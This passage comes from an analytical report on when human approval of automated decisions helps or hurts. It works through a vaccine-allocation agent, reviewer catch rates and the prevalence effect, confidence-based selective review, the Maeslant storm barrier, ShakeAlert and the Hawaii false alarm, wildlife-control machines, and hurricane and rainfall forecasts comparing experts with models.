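Counting errors gives the same weight to a clinic that runs out of vaccine during an outbreak as to one with a few doses too many. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the condition becomes 10 × c × e > f × (1 − e), and the break-even value of e falls from 7.7 to about 0.8 per cent.

If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, review is worthwhile even at a 2 per cent error rate. With each false override counted as one unit of harm, the 20 wrong allocations cause 200 units without review. With review, the 8 missed errors cause 80 units and the 49 false overrides cause 49, for a total of 129. Review therefore cuts the harm by about a third, although it nearly triples the number of wrong allocations.

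The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of ten, which needs to be justified. The van's load is fixed, so any extra doses for one clinic come out of another's delivery. If the pharmacist takes them from a clinic in the outbreak area, the false override may do as much harm as a missed error, in which case the break-even goes back to 7.7 per cent.

### The prevalence effect

The reviewer's catch rate may fall as the agent's errors become rarer, rather than stay at the 60 per cent assumed so far. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the classic laboratory experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per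 cent when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working breast-screening clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12 per cent. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the later session was a study, but one would expect them to try at least as hard with what they believed were real patients.

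In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare, with no consistent change in how well they can distinguish it from everything else. This reluctance would explain the extra misses, but it should also reduce false overrides. If the pharmacist's catch rate fell to 40 per cent and the false override rate to 1 per cent, review would raise an agent's error rate from 2 to 2.2 per cent, a much smaller increase than the fixed rates imply.

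Laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that pharmacists rarely get. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The cause is also unsettled. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

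Checking a recommendation differs somewhat from searching an image, and the evidence on automation is less uniform. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, however, reliability had no significant overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice, although they rejected less of it from the more reliable system when the display was most informative. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on better automation, but the increase was smaller than the difference in reliability warranted, so false overrides may not fall as fast as an agent improves.

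Seeing an agent fail can make reviewers more attentive for a short time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising agents, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but reviewers of an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time will rarely have just seen it fail.

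Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce missed errors, because a majority vote will miss any error that most reviewers miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses, except in a condition with 10 per cent prevalence where individuals missed more than half the targets.

### Shared blind spots

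An average catch rate can also hide which errors the reviewer catches. Suppose 60 of the agent's 100 wrong allocations are strange numbers, such as 4,000 doses for a village clinic, and the other 40 come from dead refrigerator sensors. The pharmacist catches all of the strange numbers and none of the sensor errors, which gives the same 60 per cent catch rate as before. Then the supplier fixes the strange numbers. The agent's error rate falls from 10 to 4 per cent, but the pharmacist catches none of the remaining errors and still spoils 5 per cent of the right allocations, so the final error rate rises from 8.5 to 8.8 per cent.

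Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a language model are wrong on the same cases before adopting the model. Clinicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and evaluators compare both with the correct answer. In the paper's hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 95, the model in 75, and both in 15, compared with about 7 if their errors were independent. The clinicians are therefore right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, or 80 per cent. That is roughly the highest share of the model's errors they could be expected to catch by unaided judgement, assuming that seeing its answer doesn't sway them.

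Measuring overlap in errors takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3 per cent of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60 per cent of audits of 20,000. At forty allocations a week, the vaccine department would need nearly ten years to collect 20,000 cases.

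A person may be a more independent check on a machine than another machine is. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models recognised synthetic images offered as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Correlations between people and individual models were only 0.26 to 0.34.

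### Reviewer hours and the cost of waiting

Now suppose the agent serves a whole country and makes 400 recommendations a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift without a break can finish 160. The other 240 join a queue, which reaches 1,200 by the end of a five-day week. To keep up, the reviewer could spend only 72 seconds on each, too little time to phone a clinic about its refrigerator.

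Waiting for review delays every recommendation, right or wrong, and the harm from that delay has to be counted. In the example with tenfold harm and a 2 per cent error rate, review reduced harm by 71 units per 1,000 allocations. If the delay does more than 0.071 units of harm per allocation on average, about 7 per cent of the harm from a false override, the department is better off without review.

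In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out when checking is worth the time. Suppose checking a draft takes five minutes on average and repairing an error takes ten, but an error that nobody catches takes 600 minutes to deal with. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong. Lijo assumes that a checker never introduces an error into a correct draft, so the true threshold would be higher.

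In the same model, underestimating an agent's error rate can lose more time than overestimating it. With a sufficiently error-prone agent, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but the extra missed errors turn this into an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. A manager who measures only review speed would therefore reward reviewers who underestimate the error rate.

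### Selective review

An agency that lacks the staff time to review every recommendation can have a person review only some of them. In selective review, the agent gives each recommendation a confidence score. Recommendations that score above a threshold take effect at once, and the rest wait for approval. The agency can also send every high-stakes case, such as a shipment to an outbreak area, to a person regardless of its score.

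Suppose 40 of the day's 400 recommendations are wrong and the agency reviews the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, which takes five hours. If the scores are good, those 100 might contain 30 of the errors. With the catch and false override rates used earlier, the reviewer corrects 18 errors and wrongly overrides about 4 correct recommendations, leaving roughly 26 errors. Reviewing all 400 would take four times as long and leave 34. The error rate is 30 per cent among the 100 reviewed cases, well above the break-even rate of 7.7 per cent, but only 3.3 per cent among the other 300, so reviewing those would add more errors than it removed. A higher share of errors should also help the reviewer stay alert.

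If missed errors do ten times as much harm, however, full review results in less total harm (178 units, compared with about 224) because selective review leaves the 10 errors above the threshold unchecked. If the scores carry no information, the 100 reviewed cases contain only about 10 errors. The reviewer then corrects 6 and introduces 4 or 5 new ones, so five hours of work reduce the total by only one or two errors.

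Selective review therefore depends on the agent being less confident when it is wrong. The mistake about Clinic 31 would probably go unreviewed, since the agent would report no doubt about it. A rule that requires review of all shipments to outbreak areas would at least give the pharmacist a chance to catch it.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how informative agents' confidence scores are. Their evaluation method, READY, finds the smallest amount of human review with which an agent and its reviewers together reach a chosen level of reliability. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence as a percentage. Depending on the system, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen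 wrong one 56 to 71 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. More accurate systems were no better at giving right answers higher scores than less accurate ones. Some Gemini models reported 100 per cent confidence on up to 73 per cent of cases.

Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To qualify at a reliability of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 per cent. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to Sonnet 5's confidence, which separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. At 400 cases a day and three minutes per review, the difference is nearly two hours of work a day.

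No clinician actually reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the result is sensitive to that figure:

| Assumed success of review | GPT-5.4: share reviewed | Sonnet 5: share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but the gap is much larger when reviewers are weaker. Some of the gap may also arise because a system that uses only a few confidence values offers few possible thresholds for review. In one pair of systems with identical accuracy, the first needed 61.9 per cent of its outputs reviewed and the second 33.9 per cent, even though the first system's confidence scores were better at ranking correct outputs above incorrect ones.

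Chatrath and colleagues sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person, along with any other verdict below a confidence threshold. This worked about as well as using confidence alone. It required review of 48.9 per cent of cases on average across all systems and targets, compared with 53.0 per cent for confidence alone. They had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time, but indeterminate verdicts were wrong more often than others.

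Cases that skip approval can still be checked in other ways. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a scheme for food benefits in the United States in which caseworkers handle the cases that an AI flags, and the unflagged cases remain eligible for ordinary review. An error that the AI misses may therefore still be caught, whereas one that a caseworker fails to correct after a flag is not checked again. In the simulation, this made the scheme more vulnerable to poor corrections than to missed flags.

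The agency also needs evidence that the unreviewed cases are safe to leave alone. Lijo calculates that it would have to check 352 of them and find no errors to show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.85 per cent are wrong. At three minutes each, the checks would take nearly 18 hours. If 3.3 per cent were wrong, as in the example, a sample of that size would contain about twelve errors.

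## When is it safer to let a system act without approval?

One reason to let decisions take effect without approval is a shortage of reviewers. Another is that requiring approval can add risk, because a person may take too long or make more mistakes than the machine. In the 1990s, Dutch engineers came to believe that people would make more mistakes than a machine in operating the gates that protect Rotterdam from the North Sea.

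### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier lies across the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the sea. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, normally rest in docks on opposite banks. To close the barrier, the control system floods the docks, pushes the gates into the channel and lets them fill with water until they sink to the bottom.

A computer system called BOS, from the Dutch for "decision and support system", decides when to do this. According to CGI, the company that maintains it, BOS recalculates the expected water levels every ten minutes. Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues, in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier*, list the forecast levels that matter, measured from NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to average sea level:

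- Above 2.30 metres, the computer switches from "at rest" to "operational".
- At 2.60 metres, the operational team goes to the site.
- Above 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, the gates close.

The timing of a closure also depends on the flow of the Rhine, because river water collects behind the gates while they are shut. In the Delft University of Technology thesis *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, Waasdorp (2025) explains that the gates can close once the sea passes 2 metres if the river flow is normal. When the flow exceeds 6,000 cubic metres a second, they close at slack tide, which leaves room behind them for river water.

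The case for leaving all this to a computer appears in Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, which describes how the software was built. People fail about once in a thousand times at complex tasks, they argue, and deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it is such a task. The software had to fail to close the barrier less than once in 10,000 times when closure was necessary. The limit for failing to reopen it was stricter still, at one in 100,000, because river water building up behind the gates could destroy them. (CGI attaches the figure of one in 100,000 to wrongly leaving the barrier open, but the engineers' own paper is the better guide.)

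On these numbers, an approval step would make the barrier less safe. By the break-even formula, even a reviewer who caught 90 per cent of the software's errors would improve safety only if they spoiled fewer than one in 11,000 of its correct decisions. The designers expected people to fail about eleven times that often.

These numbers are less certain than they look, though. One in a thousand is a general figure for complex tasks, and Chaudron and colleagues give no measurements of people operating this barrier. The software figures are targets, and CGI estimates that proving such reliability by testing would take at least 2,000 years. The builders relied on careful methods instead. They wrote 20,000 lines of specification in mathematical notation, which exposed significant errors in early designs, but they did not completely prove any of the 450,000 lines of program code correct.

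Later checks of the barrier's software did find faults. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found discrepancies between the specification and the code for the part of BOS that determines whether the water will be too high. The 2025 paper models BesW, the program that runs the pumps, valves and dock doors once BOS has decided to close the barrier. Of the 40 properties the team tested, 36 held immediately and one was fundamentally incorrect. The team also found that the design document allowed more pumps to run than the electricity budget permits when some pumps malfunction. These findings don't show that the barrier would have stayed open in a storm, but they do show an advantage of a fixed procedure over a duty officer's judgement, which is that engineers can search the procedure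 for mistakes years before anyone needs it.

### The closure of December 2023

The barrier first closed automatically at its normal closing level on 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on the storm, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | BOS pages the operational team |
| 03:00 | The team is in place on both banks, and BOS expects to close the gates at 20:10 |
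| 12:10 | The port receives a first warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates move into the channel |
| 21:30 | Both gates rest on the bottom |
| 05:00 next day | Shipping resumes |

The sea peaked at 3.13 metres at Hoek van Holland, near the barrier, while the water at Rotterdam reached only 2.44 metres. The team's job was to watch and to intervene if BOS failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but it did not have to intervene.

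The gates moved nineteen hours after the first page, so a person had ample time to approve the closure. The argument for automation here is therefore mainly about reliability rather than speed. The storm also shows why the designers worried about human judgement. At ten that morning, the national water centre forecast that the water at Rotterdam would reach exactly 3.00 metres, the closing level, if the barrier stayed open. A needless closure costs the port a lot of money, so someone deciding by hand might well have waited for another forecast.

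One successful closure is weak evidence of how often the barrier would fail. Even if it failed one time in ten, it would probably have closed that night. Earlier closures add little evidence, because all of them were either tests or the result of the operator intervening (Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*). The closures by intervention presumably include the first storm closure, in November 2007, when staff were in the control room throughout (Odé 2007).

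### People as a backup

The Maeslant barrier is in practice a human-on-the-loop system, although CGI calls it "fully autonomous". Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs it, says in its overview *Maeslant Barrier* that the closure is fully automatic, but that when flooding is expected a team is always on hand to monitor it and intervene manually if necessary. The official estimate of the barrier's reliability depends heavily on that team.

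The law allows the barrier to fail to close at most once in 100 requests. For Rotterdam, *Storm surge barrier performance*, a study of extreme water levels behind the barrier, ranks an operational failure during a once-in-a-century storm above every other combination of barrier failure and weather that it analyses. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (2006) records that the barrier and the smaller Hartel barrier nearby had both failed their reliability requirements in a statutory assessment.

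With so few real closures to count, Rijkswaterstaat has to calculate the probability of failure. Waasdorp describes the calculation, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with "the barrier does not close" and works down to the failures of individual parts that could cause it.
2. From the tree, software extracts the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would be enough to keep the barrier open.
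3. Where operators could rescue the situation, analysts add that recovery action to the cut set. The barrier then stays open only if the machinery fails and the operators fail as well.

If the software for a dock door fails in 2 of every 100 closures, and a crew trying to open the door by hand fails one time in ten, the recovery action reduces this cut set's contribution from 0.02 to 0.002. These numbers are invented, but dock-door software is first on the list of causes in the current fault tree. As Waasdorp describes it, recovery actions can only reduce the calculated risk. The calculation has no obvious place for a false override, in which an operator wrongly halts a good closure.

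Waasdorp gives the probability of failure before recovery actions as 0.7 in one chapter and 0.07 in another. The second must be right, because adding an event with a probability of 0.05 to the tree raises Waasdorp's total to 0.12. With 0.7, the total would have been about 0.72. The 0.56 that accompanies the 0.7 should presumably be 0.056.

The calculated chance that the machinery alone will fail to close the barrier is about 7 in 100, but the legal limit is 1 in 100. To meet that limit, operators have to step in and close the barrier in about six of every seven failures. The designers automated the routine decision because people are unreliable, yet the calculation still relies on operators to correct failures, which is harder and which they practise far less often.

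Waasdorp estimated how much operators' training matters. The human error rates came from THERP, a handbook developed for nuclear power stations, and ranged from 0.001 for a highly trained operator noticing something simple to 0.6 for an untrained one diagnosing a complex fault. Waasdorp combined these with the probability of machine failure, drew 10,000 random samples for each level of training, and scaled the results so that ordinary training gave a non-closure probability of exactly 0.01. High training then gave 0.004, less than half the ordinary value, and low training gave 0.09, nine times the ordinary value, with a tail reaching 0.35. Because the 0.01 was assumed, the useful result is the comparison between training levels.

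Waasdorp calls the human figures "unverified" because nobody has checked them against the barrier operators' performance records or systematic tests. The thesis and Rijkswaterstaat's own model of recovery actions both take their error rates from THERP, so their similar numbers do not independently confirm each other. Experts Waasdorp consulted said the figures make too little allowance for stress and time pressure. A statutory assessment in 2022 had already concluded that outsiders could not verify the reliability analysis because its assumptions, data and methods were not transparent enough. The 2023 closure did not test the human figures either, because no recovery actions were needed.

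Paper figures can miss faults that occur in practice. Nobody tested a water pump at the barrier after maintenance, and the fault was discovered only when the pump was needed. Waasdorp recommends scenario-based drills, tests after maintenance and regular audits, as in the nuclear and defence industries. Drills would also provide the missing data, because an instructor could count how often a crew opens a jammed dock door in time.

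The thesis also contains much higher totals, of 0.31 to 0.39, which Waasdorp warns against taking literally. They are largely an artefact of the formula, which counts the barrier's basic 1 per cent risk again for each extra event the experts named. The published results imply about 36 such events, so the formula would give about 0.30 even if the experts had thought none of them added any risk.

### Earthquake warnings

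There is no time to ask a person to approve an earthquake warning. ShakeAlert, run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), detects the first waves from an earthquake and sends alerts to phones before the stronger shaking arrives. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a town 70 kilometres away in about 20 seconds. If detection and delivery take 10 seconds, people have 10 seconds left to get under a table. If an operator needed another 15 seconds to look at a map and press "approve", the warning would arrive after the shaking had started.

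On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) preliminarily attributes the alert to the processing centre misinterpreting data from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such false signals were insufficient.

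Three of the five stations shared one fault, so the five amounted to closer to three independent readings, all of them wrong. An operator with a few seconds to decide would have seen five stations apparently agreeing and would probably have let the alert go out. A better defence is software that recognises when several stations depend on the same failing link. USGS says it is changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping the requirement for extremely rapid alerts.

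Another possible safeguard is to delay alerts slightly for people far from the reported earthquake. Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress who wrote to USGS about the incident, note that the alert reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area. Damaging waves from Carson City would take well over a minute to get there. In that time, stations along the way would have recorded either shaking or none, so the system might be able to check their readings before sending distant alerts without making those alerts less useful. Alerts for people close to the supposed earthquake would still have to rely on the first few readings.

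People could intervene only after the alert had gone out. Mullin and colleagues write that USGS "quickly removed" it, but neither they nor USGS say how many minutes that took. They also don't compare the false alert with the number of correct ones, and without that count a single failure can't show how far people should trust the system. Most people would tolerate a false alarm every few years alongside dozens of useful warnings, since they would lose only a minute under a table, but if false alarms were as common as real ones, many would stop taking cover.

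### A false alert that a person sent

A person in charge can still send a false alarm. During a shift-change drill on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which included the words "This is not a drill." The employee, who later claimed to have believed the attack was real, chose the live alert and clicked "yes" when the software asked for confirmation.

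The confirmation box failed because the person answering it was the one who had just made the mistake. A second person who knew about the drill could have stopped the alert, and the agency later required two people to send one. A missile warning, unlike an earthquake warning, leaves time for this. A missile from North Korea would take around twenty minutes to reach Hawaii, so a thirty-second check would delay the warning only slightly.

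The correction took 38 minutes to reach phones, partly because the agency had no message ready for a false alarm. Any system that sends warnings in seconds, whether a person or a computer triggers them, needs a retraction that someone can send almost as fast.

### Machines that act on wildlife

Some autonomous machines work in places where it would be impractical for a person to approve each action. Underwater robots can find crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and inject them with a lethal substance. Traps in the Australian outback identify passing feral cats and spray them with poisonous gel, which the cats swallow while grooming. At wind farms, camera systems detect approaching eagles and slow the turbines. In each case, people decide beforehand which species counts as a target, where the machine may operate and how certain an identification must be before the machine acts.

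The cat trap has the least room for error. A cat passes in a second or two, too quickly for a ranger to check a photograph, and nobody can take the poison back. Even an accurate trap can hit many other animals, because most of the animals that pass aren't cats. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 animals pass, 20 of them cats, and the trap sprays 90 per cent of the cats and 1 per cent of everything else. It would hit 18 cats and about 10 other animals. If the trapping works and only 2 of the next 1,000 animals are cats, the trap would hit about 2 cats and still hit about 10 other animals. The same problem applies to any machine that targets something rare. As the pest disappears, other species make up a growing share of the animals hit, so an error rate that was acceptable at first may become unacceptable.

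People can check a system's decisions before they let it act without approval. For example, rangers can run an automated cat trap without its poison, so that it only photographs each animal and records whether it would have sprayed. They can then review the photos, count the trap's mistakes, and keep it unarmed where it mistakes a threatened species for a cat.

Queensland University of Technology built an early starfish robot called COTSbot. In its first planned trials on live starfish, a person would confirm each identification before the robot injected the animal. Starfish stay still long enough for the robot to wait for this approval. The university planned to drop this approval step once the robot had proved reliable, which is sensible as long as the trial reefs resemble those where the robot will later work alone.

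With turbines, by contrast, failing to act does more harm than acting unnecessarily. Slowing a turbine for a raven wastes a few minutes of electricity, while failing to slow it for an eagle may kill the bird. The operator can therefore set the cameras to react to anything that might be an eagle and accept many false stops. Asking a person to confirm each bird would save some electricity but lead to eagle deaths.

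### Conditions that favour autonomy

Lack of time is the most obvious reason to let a system act alone, and it is decisive for earthquake alerts. When a warning gives minutes or hours, agencies often have an expert confirm the alarm first. Because a lack of time is easy to exaggerate, an organisation that claims to have no time for approval should be able to say how long approval takes and how much notice it has. A shortage of time isn't a necessary condition, since the Maeslant barrier is automated even though there is plenty of time for approval.

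Without human approval, something else has to make the machine's decision trustworthy. At the barrier, it helps that the trigger is a number. The forecast may be wrong, but whether it exceeds 3.00 metres at Rotterdam has a definite answer, unlike whether there is "enough vaccine for an outbreak".

A well-defined trigger also lets people test the system on cases whose outcome they know. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues tested a forecasting model used for a different decision at the same barrier, whether the coming days will be safe for maintenance. They ran it on 16 years of past forecasts and compared the results with the water levels that followed. In 33.1 per cent of cases the model gave a false alarm, predicting high water that did not come. Making it less sensitive reduced the false alarms but caused it to miss dangerous water more often. Staff had been using the model since late 2021, with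 thresholds that experts had chosen by judgement, before anyone evaluated it in this depth. That was defensible because they use the model only as advice, but a system that acts by itself should be tested this way first.

The decision also depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do. Taking cover unnecessarily is a nuisance, and a turbine slowed by mistake can speed up again. Closing the Maeslant barrier needlessly does far more harm, and if the gates then failed to reopen, the river could flood the land behind them, so the designers required opening to be more reliable than closing. When a mistake would cause severe, permanent harm, such as a trap poisoning a rare animal, a short warning time isn't enough to justify autonomy, and it may be better not to install the machine there.

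The case against autonomy is strongest where past performance is a poor guide to the future. The Maeslant barrier has never faced the extreme storm it was designed for, and one of Waasdorp's experts thought such conditions might make it up to twice as likely to fail. Its parts are also ageing, but the reliability analysis still largely assumes that they fail at a constant rate. As the sea rises, the barrier will have to close more often, leaving engineers fewer safe days for maintenance. Permission to act without approval should therefore expire unless the tests are renewed, and the backup team needs regular practice at handling the failures it is meant to correct.

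An organisation can require approval for one decision but not for a closely related one. If the temperature in the health department's cold store passes 8 degrees, the upper limit for many vaccines, at three in the morning, the system can start the backup cooling without approval. The trigger is clear, staff can test it any afternoon, and a false start wastes only some electricity. Thursday's allocation of doses to clinics does need approval, because the pharmacist has eighteen hours to check it, no single number defines a good plan, and doses sent to the wrong clinic may be gone before anyone notices.

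## Do experts correct automated forecasts, alarms and outbreak signals?

Weather agencies' records are some of the best evidence on whether experts improve on a machine's advice. Forecasters find out within days whether changing a forecast helped, whereas a pharmacist who changes an allocation may never find out. The agencies have also been comparing forecasts with the actual weather for decades.

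### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Its forecasters look at the output of many computer models, then judge for themselves where the storm will go and how strong its winds will be over the next five days. After the season, staff compare each forecast with a careful reconstruction of what the storm did.

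Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, made this comparison for 2025, the first season in which the NHC used AI models in its real-time work. The strongest of them for predicting a storm's path came from Google DeepMind. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between a storm's forecast position and its actual one:

| Days ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
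|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Copying DeepMind's three-day position every time would have cut the forecasters' error in the Atlantic by 18 per cent, or about 15 nautical miles, though Cangialosi and colleagues call the model's lead there slight. They scored only guidance that forecasters could have had while they were working. But nobody could have known in advance that the model would do better, and handing the forecast over to it would have been rash because it was new and was missing for the first storms of the season.

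The forecasters did improve on the older guidance. Before 2025, one of the best aids was HCCA, which blends several models and corrects for their past biases. Its three-day forecasts in the Atlantic were off by an average of 87.4 nautical miles, compared with 81.4 for the forecasters.

Forecasters also did better against DeepMind's model on wind speed than on position. Their three-day wind forecasts were off by an average of 10.5 knots in the eastern Pacific, compared with 12.9 for DeepMind's, and both were off by 14.6 in the Atlantic. The hardest storms to forecast are those that strengthen by 30 knots or more within a day, and they can hit a coast that prepared for a much weaker storm. From 2023 to 2025, forecasters anticipated a larger share of these episodes than the models did and scored better on a measure that penalises false alarms. However, DeepMind's model was not part of the comparison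 for most of that period.

DeepMind's model kept its lead on storm tracks in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and Pacific combined. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The two were about level on wind speed, and HCCA beat both. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead on tracks in mid-October.

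These figures are preliminary, and last year's final figures changed the picture a little. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) had reported that DeepMind was beating the official track forecasts, but in the final report the official forecasts were slightly more accurate at five days in the Atlantic. The 2026 Atlantic season was quiet, with ten named storms and one hurricane according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), which means much of the evidence must come from the Pacific.

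Hurricane Isaias shows why the choice of model matters. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first had the storm heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. Lowry adds that the main European and American physics-based models predicted its arrival at least a day too late. A forecaster who relied on the conventional models over DeepMind's would have put the wrong stretch of coast on alert.

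These comparisons all measure error against what the storm did, which is much better than measuring whether forecasters and models agreed. But they don't give a catch rate or a false override rate. The NHC has used DeepMind's model in its official forecasts since 2025, so the scores compare the model with forecasters who have already seen its output. NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, found that the official track forecast for Hurricane Melissa in 2025 was better than nearly all the models, and that DeepMind's was comparable to the official forecast or slightly better. The forecasters may have reached their track by their own judgement or by following the model. To find out, someone would have to check whether each departure from DeepMind's track brought the forecast closer to the storm's actual path.

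### Steadiness and other things the scores miss

Part of the forecasters' accuracy deficit is deliberate. A model starts afresh with each run, and its predicted track can swing one way and back again within twelve hours. Forecasters prefer to see whether a shift persists before they move the official track very far. Local 10 explains that the NHC accepts some loss of accuracy to keep the track steady, because a county can't repeatedly order and cancel an evacuation within a day.

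When Hurricane Lowell brushed past Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped about before settling on a more easterly path. The official forecast moved east in small steps. Franklin thought it settled on the final track faster than the model did, and with steadier timing. The official forecast may therefore have been easier to act on, despite its larger average error.

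When a model's jump turns out to be right, the forecasters' caution counts as an error. Cangialosi and colleagues measure steadiness separately, and from 2023 to 2025 the official forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than four of the leading forecasting aids did. The purpose of steadier forecasts is better evacuations, but the researchers don't measure whether steadiness led to them. A program could also produce steadier forecasts without a person, by averaging a model's last few runs.

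Forecasters also do work that a distance in nautical miles doesn't measure. They explain to mayors how sure they are, check that the predicted winds are consistent with the predicted fronts, and discard spurious storms that appear in one model's output. If a centre wants to keep forecasters for this work, it should evaluate them on it too.

### Forty years of rain and temperature

The record for rain is longer and begins well before AI models. Forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center, another part of NOAA, draw national maps of expected rainfall. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared these maps with the models the forecasters could consult. They used the threat score. For an inch of rain in a day, this is the number of places where an inch was forecast and fell, divided by the number where it was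 forecast, fell, or both. A perfect forecast scores 1, and both misses and false alarms lower the score.

The forecasters' first-day forecasts scored 20 to 40 per cent better than those of the two main American models over the two decades to 2012. They scored 5 to 15 per cent better than those of the stronger European model between 2008 and 2012.

Forecasters kept this lead as the models improved. The threat score of the main American global model, GFS, rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At that rate, it would have needed about 13 more years to match the forecasters' 2012 score. An earlier calculation for 2001 had given 14 years. The forecasters' yearly scores had correlations of about 0.9 with the models' scores. Better models led to better human forecasts, and the forecasters' improvement over the models stayed roughly constant.

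The results change when forecasters are compared with the best available software. Novak and colleagues also scored a product that combined several models and corrected for their tendency to predict too much or too little rain. It was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline. In 2012, its scores were statistically indistinguishable from the forecasters' for both one inch of rain and three inches, where one might expect experience to count most. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected version of the European model was significantly better than the forecasters.

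An agency that compares its experts only with raw model output can therefore credit them with an improvement that a simple statistical correction would also have made. Similarly, if the pharmacist's main contribution at the vaccine department is to add 10 per cent to every rural clinic's allocation because the agent always sends too little, the department could have the agent add the 10 per cent.

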